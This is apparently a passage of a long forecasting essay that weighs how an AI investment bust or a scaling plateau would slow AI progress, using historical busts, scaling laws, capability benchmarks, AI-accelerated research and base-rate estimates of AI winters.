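| US telecoms, 2000–02 | Shareholders, lenders, suppliers | Fibre; decades | Demand far below forecasts | $306 billion in 2000 | 60% in two years |
| Self-driving, 2021–23 | Carmakers, private investors | Software, test vehicles | Few paid rides before 2022 | — | 85% in two years |
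| AI, 2026 | Hyperscalers, shareholders, lenders, suppliers | Chips; two to five years | 15–18% of capex at Microsoft and Amazon | $194 billion of hyperscaler bonds in six months | None by early December |

The telecoms bust is the best match for AI in who pays for the investment and how. According to The Business Times, hyperscalers issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025. They issued another $194 billion in early 2026. If they spend $700 billion on capital assets in 2026, the early 2026 bonds equal more than half of six months' spending, although companies also borrow for other purposes.

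Railways are the closest comparison for AI's revenue relative to investment. In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft and Amazon were earning $60 billion to $70 billion a year from AI, against about $400 billion of capital spending, a slightly lower ratio than the railways' in 1847. But railway revenue grew 12 per cent that year, while Anthropic's grew 47 per cent in a single quarter of 2026. If their growth lasted, AI companies could close the gap between revenue and investment much faster than the railways could.

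Investors in AI are unsure about different things than investors in either network were. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) reports that Odlyzko is unimpressed by the comparison with railways because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. Trains in 1847 did what their builders expected, and investors misjudged only how many people would pay to ride them and what the lines would cost. Investors in AI must also guess how good future models will be. The AI winters are therefore still better evidence about a scaling plateau, since researchers then hit limits in their methods. The infrastructure busts are more useful for understanding how spending falls when the technology works but earns too little.

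These two booms are weaker evidence of how often investment booms fail. People remember them because they ended in crashes, and a forecaster who picked only such cases would conclude that every boom fails. A fair set of cases would include profitable booms, such as the railway mania of the 1830s. The measured size of a crash also varies greatly, depending on whether the forecaster counts telecoms alone or all information technology.

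### What a bust would leave behind

Some people think that investment bubbles are good for society even when investors lose money. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has distinguished "industrial" bubbles, which leave something useful behind, from purely financial ones. In support of the broader view, Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies captured only 3.7 per cent of the value of new ideas in America between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers.

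William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that funding railways in this way left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Rival companies had proposed several lines between the same towns. Nordhaus's estimate is an average for all innovation, so it doesn't show that a rush of duplicated projects creates more value than slower investment would.

The argument is even weaker for AI because of its chips. Railway track and fibre-optic cable stay useful for decades, and investors who bought bankrupt telecoms networks cheaply made large profits. According to The Business Times, though, a chip may be profitable for only two to five years before newer ones make it uncompetitive.

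The Business Times puts the share of American fibre in use in 2001 at a small single-digit percentage. If it was 5 per cent and traffic doubled every year, customers would have needed a little over four years to fill the network. A cable with a thirty-year life would still have had almost 26 years left, whereas a chip bought at the start of such a glut would have less than a year of useful life left, or none. Owners could run old chips for longer if the rent covered the electricity, but they would have a much less valuable asset than a telecoms company's creditors did.

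One advantage of short-lived equipment is that a glut of it clears sooner. A railway company with too much track in 1850 could wait decades before replacing it, whereas a cloud company with too many chips must buy again within a few years or let its capacity decline. Doms's figures fit this pattern. By the end of 2003, American businesses were spending 4 per cent more on computers than three years earlier, but 18 per cent less on communications equipment, which lasts longer. Telecoms companies had also overbuilt more than computer buyers had, so the life of the equipment explains only part of the difference.

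After an AI bust, trained models would still work, engineers could move to new employers, and data-centre buildings and their power connections should last much longer than the chips inside. In Huxiu's data, 22 per cent of the founders of Chinese large-model companies came from companies in an earlier AI boom, most often in computer vision. For leading American model laboratories the figure was 8.5 per cent, and their founders mostly came from other leading laboratories or large technology companies. How much earlier failures help the next boom therefore seems to vary considerably between countries.

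### Slow recoveries and continued progress

As hyperscalers' shares fell in 2026, the economist Paul Krugman argued that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably a worse one than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. He expected unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession were short and shallow.

The railway bust only partly supports Krugman's forecast. Britain was in depression in 1848 and part of 1849, but Odlyzko's table lists business conditions as prosperous by 1850, while railway investment was still falling. Quinn argues that a burst bubble does limited damage when banks have stayed out of it, as they did in the 1840s. The forecast is more convincing for a boom that depends on borrowing, as the AI boom increasingly does.

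His argument is about jobs and output, which can recover slowly even while use of a technology grows rapidly. The railways' rising revenue and the steady growth of internet traffic are limited evidence that technology advances through a bust, because they measure use, and customers can use a network more while its engineers stop improving it. Noam (2006) reports that telecoms research and development withered after the crash, as capital investment fell by half. The industry did not stabilise until 2004.

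Computers were less affected. Their prices, adjusted for quality, fell by an average of 21 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000 and by about 14 per cent a year over the next three years. Doms thinks technical progress explains most of this decline. If so, progress slowed by about a third, to roughly its early-1990s rate, which would not count as a stall. The slowdown began in 2000, before businesses cut their spending, so the bust can't have been its only cause.

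## Estimating how far progress would slow

AI progress is more exposed to an investment bust than progress in computers was after the dot-com crash, because developers improve their models partly by spending more on compute each year. Progress could also slow while money was plentiful, if adding compute no longer improved models much. The likelihood of that depends on how much models improve with more compute and data, which researchers have measured in some detail.

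### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs so that they can predict the loss of larger ones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the best-known one in 2022 and used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

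Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network, and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The 1.69 stands for the part of language that no model could predict. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten, which takes about 100 times as much compute, lowers the loss to 1.81, and doing so again lowers it to 1.75. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.12, and the second by only about 0.06.

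The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. His figure matches an older scaling law, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020. In that law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable part of the loss, but no amount of compute removes the rest. Under either law, steady gains require exponentially growing compute.

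Customers pay for capability rather than lower loss, though, and small reductions in loss have come with large gains in what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

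*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family used the same methods and differed mainly in compute. Increasing compute by a given factor increased the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. An online analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, found that ten times more compute increased task length only about 3.2 times when it included only GPT models, but that estimate used just four data points.

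So the same extra compute that barely lowers the loss may triple the length of task a model can handle. The evidence for this is thin. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points and estimated most of the horizons from other tests. Their line also levelled off for the largest models. Correcting for models trained on too little data for their size removed part of this levelling, but some of it may be real.

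### Earlier claims of a plateau

In late 2024, reports spread that the newest and largest models had disappointed their developers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known believer in scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling had been followed by one of "wonder and discovery". The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him but argues that it was too early to declare model scaling dead.

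Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines more than fifty tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score on the index was about 143 in December 2024 and 174 by November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's and METR's data, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, several months before the talk of a plateau.

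The pessimists were partly right about the method they had in mind. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. The 6-point figure probably understates what ordinary scaling could have achieved, because developers moved their best people and ideas to reasoning models. But progress would probably have been much slower without the new method.

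The claim came back when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it a small improvement. Two months later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) took the opposite view in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, noting that the best 50 per cent time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. It reached 4 hours 49 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 late in the year, and roughly 17 hours by April 2026. In the fifteen months after GPT-5's release, the best score on Epoch's index rose by 24 points from GPT-5's 150.

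In 2025, people who tracked only reliability had a better case for suspecting a plateau. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out that Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Within months, however, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours.

Both claims were therefore wrong about the year that followed. A plateau could still happen, but these two errors show that disappointment with one prominent model is poor evidence of it. In each case the critics looked at a single developer or method while others were improving.

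### What the two measures can miss

The index and METR's horizon give a rough test for a stall. If the index was rising by 14 points a year, a stall would mean fewer than 7 points a year for two years. Globaia estimates that METR's horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, so a stall would mean a doubling time longer than 258 days. The two measures agree well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon has corresponded to about five points on the index, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days.

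Neither is a direct measure of useful ability. METR considers its horizons unreliable above 16 hours, because it has too few tasks that long. A January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But by April the best model had reached the end of the scale, so a stall in 2027 could go unnoticed on such a chart.

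The index has an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement at the top as at the bottom. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole series when it adds models, which can change old scores by a few points. The tests lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

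Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is very large. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how often their models completed tasks for their own staff. The models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from Epoch's index would be 33 to 41 times longer. He also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete for its staff grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

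The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Staff may also give a model harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, his data are the best available reason to doubt that doubling a test horizon doubles the length of the work a company can hand over to a model.

### Why progress might slow now

Ord's argument is mainly about cost. Developers train a model once, but they pay for a reasoning model's long chains of thought every time someone uses it. He told 80,000 Hours about a puzzle that OpenAI's o3 solved at great expense, though his ten-year-old child could solve it and a person hired online would charge less than $5. If recent gains came from making models think longer, each further gain may raise the running cost sharply. Ord has said he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

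In the most important reply, Bengio and colleagues say that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, and infer that developers still have clever methods to find. Both accounts can be correct, because Ord describes what happens if developers keep scaling up the same methods. The disagreement is over whether someone finds the next method before the current one becomes too expensive. Reasoning models arrived in time in 2024, but one success is weak evidence that new methods will keep arriving in time.

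Other critics doubt the basic method. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks at Bell Laboratories, argues that models trained mainly on text do not adequately represent how the physical world works and will not reach human-level intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks remain unreliable on cases unlike their training examples and that developers need to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but several years of very rapid progress followed soon after.

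Both critics could still be right about the final limit. Lighthill was right that the programs of 1972 would never become general, and expert systems did have a ceiling. But a method that cannot reach human-level intelligence may improve for years before it stops, and neither critic has a measurement of how close the limit is. Their arguments are stronger evidence for an eventual plateau than for one by 2028.

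Data and electricity could impose a limit sooner. In the Chinchilla formula, a developer who runs out of text can no longer reduce the data term. If D is fixed at 1.4 trillion fragments of text, that term stays at 0.16 and the loss cannot fall below 1.85, however large the model becomes. Developers try to avoid this by having models generate training data and by giving them problems with checkable answers. They have fewer ways to get around a shortage of electricity, especially if American voters and local officials keep blocking data centres.

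Chip designs may also make progress uneven. A forum comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that developers could already train larger models than most existing hardware could run efficiently. It predicts the next step in model size from Google and Anthropic in late 2026 or early 2027, while Nvidia's equivalent hardware would not be plentiful until late 2028 or 2029. For a year or two, such a gap between generations might be mistaken for a plateau.

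The most direct evidence about these limits comes from inside Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their finding that nothing in algorithms, compute or data seemed likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. The researchers were not confident in this, because their understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times. Their finding makes a scaling plateau in 2027 look less likely at one leading company, but it is little evidence about 2028 or later.

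### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

An investment bust would slow progress in a different way, and its effect is easier to calculate. Developers improve models by using more compute and by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Multiplying the amount of compute by the gain in efficiency gives effective compute, the amount a developer using the old methods would need for the same result. Compute grows because developers spend more and because better hardware provides more compute per dollar.

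Growth factors multiply, so it is convenient to take their logarithms, which add:

yearly progress = ln(spending growth) + ln(hardware improvement) + ln(algorithmic improvement)

Globaia estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If we make the rough assumption that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by about 3.5 each year.

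| Source of progress | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.6 times | 1.27 | 44% |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 0.34 | 12% |
| Algorithms | 3.5 times | 1.25 | 44% |
| Effective compute | 17.5 times | 2.86 | 100% |

If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, hardware and algorithms would still contribute 1.59 of the original 2.86. Progress would continue at 56 per cent of trend, slower than the industry is used to but not quite a stall.

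Algorithms would probably slow down too, because researchers need compute to find better ones. They try an idea on a small model, then on a larger one, and most ideas fail. Whitfill and colleagues represent this with an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of algorithmic quality, and with it the growth rate of time horizons.

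Under this rule, flat spending would slow progress much more. Compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 5, which is 21 per cent of its earlier growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress and progress as a whole would also fall to 21 per cent of their earlier rates.

Progress would take years to slow that much, however. Researchers keep their large stock of experimental compute when the budget stops growing. They continue to find improvements, and find fewer each year only because the easy ones have gone. If β is 1, which is a guess, the equation puts progress at 43 per cent of trend in the first year of flat spending and at an average of 37 per cent over two years.

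The same method works for a fall in spending. The table below gives average progress over two years as a percentage of trend. The third row shows the smallest fall that counts as an investment bust, and the last row shows one about as bad as the American telecoms bust of 2000–02.

| Spending over two years | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow gradually (β = 1) | Algorithms slow in step with compute |
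|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stays flat | 56% | 37% | 21% |
| Falls by a third | 48% | 28% | 8% |
| Falls by 60% | 40% | 17% | — |

The last cell is empty because compute would be shrinking in that case, and the simple rule would then imply that algorithms get worse, even though researchers would still know how to use the existing ones.

The gradual column is the most realistic, since experiments matter but their effects take time. In that column, either an investment bust or two years of flat spending would cause a stall. Progress would continue in every case. With flat spending, a horizon that had been doubling every 129 days would instead double about once a year, close to the pace some forecasters would have called rapid in 2020.

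A one-time cut in compute would delay progress much less than a lasting slowdown in compute growth. If developers lost half their compute overnight but then kept expanding at the old rate, they would fall behind by about three months (ln 2 ÷ 2.86 years). Even if algorithms depended entirely on compute, the delay would be about five months, the time compute takes to double. A bust would therefore cause a long delay mainly if it kept investors away for years, as the railway bust did.

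### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. By their estimate, models would manage month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the trend simply continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would have to happen during the slow period.

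Those dates are already outdated. The forecast started from a horizon that had doubled every seven months since 2019, but the horizon has grown much faster since the forecast was made, and OpenAI's spending plans have changed. The rule connecting compute to progress is more useful than the dates, but it is based on a period when compute and horizons both grew steadily. Two steady trends will always look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. The forum analysis of training compute found that a model's release date predicted its horizon better than the compute used to train it, which suggests that other things were also improving.

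### Installed chips and who would use them

A fall in spending on new chips would take time to reduce the computing power available to researchers, because they could still use the old chips. Suppose chips last four years and a company has bought 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computing power in successive years, for a total of 15. It then halves its purchases to 4 units a year. After one year it has retired the oldest unit and has 18. After two years it has 20. Its total doesn't shrink until the fourth year, when it falls to 16.

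After halving its purchases, the company still has more compute than before the cut for three years, although growth drops from 100 per cent a year to 20 per cent and then 11. This period would be shorter if chips wore out or became uncompetitive sooner. A developer that rents its chips on short contracts would not have this protection, since it could lose them within months.

A developer that is short of money will try to keep its paying customers, so it will probably take compute away from training and experiments. If customers use 60 per cent of its compute and research uses 40 per cent, cutting total compute by 20 per cent without reducing what customers get halves the compute for research. The projections by Whitfill and colleagues cover only compute for research and training, and a forecaster who used total AI spending instead could miss such a cut.

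The failure of a large developer would have mixed effects on progress. Its unfinished models might never be released, and teams that worked well together would break up. Much of what a laboratory has learned is secret, so a rival might have to rediscover it. But the failed company's creditors would want to rent out its chips, and a surviving competitor could use them for a larger training run than either company could have afforded alone. The best model might then keep improving even as the industry's total compute fell.

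### Whether AI research assistants change the result

These calculations assume that people do research at a steady pace. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the main evidence that this is no longer true. Its report, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its researchers guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

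METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one large jump could explain the scores of the public models alone, and that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

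There are good reasons for caution about the estimate:

- Adding other companies' models reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, in which case part of its gain was not an advance for the field.
- Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better by comparison.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could help competitors speed up.
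- METR's own team disagreed about some of the results, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic for access, which some critics think makes it a weak check on the company. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI contributed less to the acceleration, and a bust would slow progress more.

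Reports from individual researchers are weaker still. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People are also bad at judging their own productivity. A trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. In a February update, METR (2026) thought AI was probably saving programmers more time by then, but its new data were too distorted by who took part to show how much.

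Code output alone does not show how much AI has sped up research. In a July note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output would imply about the speed of research. The rise could mean that AI made coding at least 23 times faster but the extra code was worth little, so researchers spent most of their time on other bottlenecks. It could also mean that AI sped up coding much less but each additional piece of code was valuable.

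Naam's finding that models reliably complete only short tasks on their own is compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little important work without supervision. An assistant that saves a researcher fifteen minutes many times a day could speed up a laboratory considerably.

The effect on the worked example depends on why the pace doubled. Suppose METR is right that progress doubled while compute grew as before. Yearly progress then rises from 2.86 to 5.72, and all of the increase must come from algorithms. If spending then stayed flat and the faster algorithmic progress continued, progress would run at 78 per cent of the new pace, still over one and a half times the old one. But if algorithms slowed in step with compute, progress would again fall to 21 per cent. AI assistance therefore makes the outcome of a bust more uncertain,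 because a larger share of progress depends on how well research would continue without growing budgets.

After such a doubling, progress would count as stalled compared with late 2026 even if models were still improving at nine-tenths of their 2025 rate.

Nobody yet knows whether the speed-up was a one-time change or will compound. If the pace stays where it is, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each improvement speeds up the next, it could equal four or five years, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as reported by Globaia. METR's data fit both possibilities. The old AI winters offer no evidence about this kind of feedback loop, because expert systems never produced one.

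AI research assistants need chips, and in a bust they would compete for those chips with customers, training runs and experiments. Better algorithms could make up part of the loss. If the same 3.5-fold yearly improvement applied to running models as well as training them, a laboratory that halved its assistants' compute would regain the original amount of assistance in about seven months. It would still need enough compute to test the assistants' ideas.

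## Turning the record into a probability

A forecast needs the probability of a bust or a plateau as well as an estimate of how much either would slow progress. Forecasters can use the AI winters to get a starting figure for that probability, but the figure depends heavily on how they count the winters.

### Counting winters per year

Suppose winters arrive at random at a fixed yearly rate, λ. The chance of getting through t years without one is then e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster averages over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. With n winters in T years, the result is:

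chance of at least one winter in the next t years = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + 0.5)

T / (T + t) is the length of the record divided by the combined length of the record and the forecast period. For the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 and a five-year forecast, it is 70/75, or 0.933. Each winter on record raises the exponent on this fraction, which lowers the chance of five years without a winter.

The extra 0.5 comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption about an unknown rate. It adds half a winter to the count, so a record with no winters would not imply that a winter was impossible. Statisticians like it because it gives the same answer whether they work in winters per year or years per winter.

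With two winters in the record, the chance of another within five years is 1 − 0.933^2.5, or 16 per cent. Treating the observed rate of one winter every 35 years as exact would give 13 per cent. The table below gives results for other counts of winters.

| Winters counted | All 70 years | Boom years only |
|---|---|---|
| One (late 1980s) | 10% | 15% |
| Two (adding the mid-1970s) | 16% | 27% |
| Three (adding machine translation in 1966) | 21% | 35% |

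The right-hand column counts only boom years, because a winter has to follow a boom. In 1995, for example, the field was hardly at risk of a new winter. If the booms ran from 1956 to 1973, from 1980 to 1987 and from 2012 to 2026, they add up to about 38 years. Someone who agrees with Haigh that the 1970s were not a winter should also treat 1956 to 1987 as one long boom, which makes 45 boom years and gives the 15 per cent in the top row.

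A rate based on two events is very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between one winter every 122 years and one every 13. The chance of a winter within five years is 4 per cent at the lower rate and 33 per cent at the higher. If AI had no winter before 2031, the estimated chance of one in the following five years would be 15 per cent, only slightly below the current five-year estimate of 16 per cent.

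### Counting booms instead

The forecaster can also ask what share of AI booms ended in a winter. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will turn out the same way:

chance = (k + 1) / (m + 2)

Here m is the number of finished booms and k is the number that ended in a winter. The rule adds one imaginary boom that ended in a winter and one that did not, so that two cases cannot produce a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. If both finished booms ended in winters, the chance that the present one will is 3/4, or 75 per cent. If only one did, the chance is 50 per cent. But if the 1970s brought no winter because the first boom continued, only one boom has finished. It ended in a winter, so the chance is 67 per cent.

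These figures set no time limit, so a 75 per cent chance that the boom will end in a winter is compatible with a very low chance of one before 2031. A rough way to add a date is to assume that something of unknown lifespan that has already lasted *a* years has a chance of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. A boom that began in 2012 would then have a 14/19, or 74 per cent, chance of lasting five more years, and a 26 per cent chance of ending in that time. Multiplying that 26 per cent by the 75 per cent chance that the boom ends in a winter gives a 20 per cent chance of a winter within five years.

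That is close to the yearly estimates, but only because of the starting date chosen. If the present boom began with ChatGPT in late 2022, it is four years old, and the same calculation gives 42 per cent. The choice of unit matters at least as much as the choice of cases. Counting three winters instead of one raises the all-years estimate by about 11 points, and so does keeping two winters but counting only boom years. Counting booms without a date gives a figure several times higher from the same history.

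### How far to trust the count

The two AI winters are a small sample, and they were not independent. Both may partly reflect reliance on one sponsor, DARPA, and one family of methods, in which case they provide less information than two independent events would.

Historians also drew the winters' boundaries after they knew what had happened. *AI Winter* dates the winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93. If all the other years since 1956 count as boom years, there are 58 of them, and two winters give a five-year estimate of 19 per cent. If the modern boom started only in 2022, there are 28 boom years, and the estimate is 34 per cent. A forecaster can get almost any moderate figure by moving one date, which is a good reason to fix the dates before calculating.

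The formula also assumes that the risk is the same in every year counted, and there is little reason to believe this. A laboratory funded by grants in 1965 and a company borrowing to build data centres in 2026 face different risks. The yearly risk could rise if financial commitments grow faster than sales, or fall if more customers depend on the product.

The most serious problem is that a winter is not the same event as an investment bust or a stall. No surviving data series shows that spending on the whole field fell by a third within two years in either winter. If the forecaster counts only confirmed busts, n is zero and the five-year chance is 3 per cent. That is surely too low, since missing data don't prove that spending held up. But without those data, applying even the 16 per cent figure to an investment bust requires a further judgement.

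### Forecasts of a winter

Few published forecasts define a stall or an investment bust precisely enough to compare with these figures. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a forum post written soon after ChatGPT's release, is close in subject. It gives three likely causes of a winter: scaling could stop working, models could keep failing on cases unlike their training data, or companies could run out of good data. The author did not think a winter very likely, and expected ChatGPT and many similar models to be profitable within a year or two. OpenAI was still losing more than $10 billion a quarter in late 2026, although a company can lose money developing new models while making money on existing ones. All three causes are technical, so the post is more relevant to a scaling plateau than to a bust.

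In *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict the index's value at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters predicted −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no avoids arguments about whether a winter has begun, but it does not produce a probability that one will begin.

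In late October 2025, the prediction market *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat* gave an 18 per cent chance that people would deliberately cause an AI winter by the end of the decade, down from 24 per cent in a September copy of the same question. For a yes, polls in three rich countries, including the United States, must show that most people see AI as a threat to humanity, and someone must then deliberately slow AI development significantly. The market had attracted only about 50 traders, and its creator will decide part of the outcome subjectively. The estimate is also a year old, so it does not account for the 2026 elections. Above all, it concerns a deliberate pause, which past winters cannot help to predict.

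### The press index

The most widely reported estimate of late 2026 concerns a financial bubble. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, another forum post, defines a bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed what long-term fundamentals justify. In *Crying Wolf: Media Warnings and the Predictability of Financial Bubbles*, Marco Grotteria of London Business School, with Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge, tried to detect bubbles from what journalists wrote, according to Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah*.

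Researchers used language models to read 795,964 articles that The Economist had published since 1843. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that about 468,000 of them discussed financial markets substantially. The researchers compared the text with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries and found five especially useful signs: speculative stories, warnings from regulators, excessive risk-taking, worries about overvaluation, and reports of euphoria. They then used three statistical models to turn the scores into the probability that a bubble was under way.

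For September 2026, one model gave 97 per cent and the other two gave about 40 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026). All three figures were far above the models' historical averages. Kurir reports that the first model gave 89 per cent before the Baring banking crisis in 1889, 92 per cent in 2000 and 97 per cent in 2007.

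The paper's title refers to its finding that the press warns far too often. On average, the articles implied a 20 per cent chance of a severe market fall within six months, but one followed only 5.7 per cent of the time. According to the Financial Times columnist Toby Nangle, quoted in Roush (2026), *Business journalists and bubbles*, the implied chance never fell below 12 per cent, and every month of the 170 years had at least one article warning of a bubble. Because a single warning is very weak evidence, the researchers looked instead for times when warnings were much more common than usual.

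This works moderately well. In a randomly chosen pair of one bubble month and one ordinary month, the researchers' preferred index is higher in the bubble month 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the dot-com bubble the figure is 94 per cent, which Wilkins mistakes for the model's probability that a bubble existed.

The 97 per cent in the headlines is the estimated chance that a bubble existed, and it would be a similar mistake to read it as the chance that the bubble was about to burst. Portfolio notes that the warning signs often come months or years before share prices peak. The researchers also acknowledge that their language models had already learned about past crashes in training, which may have affected how they scored old articles. A model trained on accounts of the 1929 crash may rate an article from 1928 as more alarming than a reader at the time would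 have. A proper test of the index would use only events later than the models' training data, and there are very few of those.

The index can still inform a forecast of a bust if the forecaster also estimates how likely a bust is with and without a bubble. Suppose, for illustration, that an investment bust would follow within five years 35 per cent of the time if there is a bubble in AI shares, and 5 per cent of the time if there isn't. The disagreement between the three models is then large enough to double the chance of a bust, from 17 per cent if the chance of a bubble is 40 per cent to 34 per cent if it is 97 per cent.

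### Other evidence from financial markets

Market history offers many more cases than AI history, but it mostly concerns share prices. In October 2026 the research firm Yardeni published a meter of bubble conditions, described in Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni’s Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet*. The meter read 83 out of 100 for signs of a bubble, such as high valuations, but only 34 for the credit and interest-rate pressures that had ended earlier bubbles. There had been 54 quarters with a similar combination of scores since 1965. Only 9 per cent of them were followed within two years by a bear market in American shares, usually defined as a fall of at least 20 per cent, compared with 42 per cent of quarters when both scores were high.

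The 9 per cent represents only about five of the 54 quarters. One bear market can fall within two years of as many as eight consecutive quarters, so all five could precede the same one. The underlying sample may be hardly larger than the number of AI winters. The distinction between bubbles and triggers is still sensible, and it fits the telecoms bust, in which companies that depended on new loans cut their spending quickly.

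Samuel Hanson of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied borrowing more systematically in a 2022 article in The Journal of Finance, which covered 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. According to a summary by the Greek news site iefimerida, when lending and asset prices had both grown rapidly in the same sector over three years, the chance of a financial crisis in the next three years was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in normal periods. Hanson says amber lights are flashing over AI. But a financial crisis is different from a fall in AI spending. Investors could abandon data centres without causing banks to fail, and a crisis that began elsewhere could cut off loans to AI companies.

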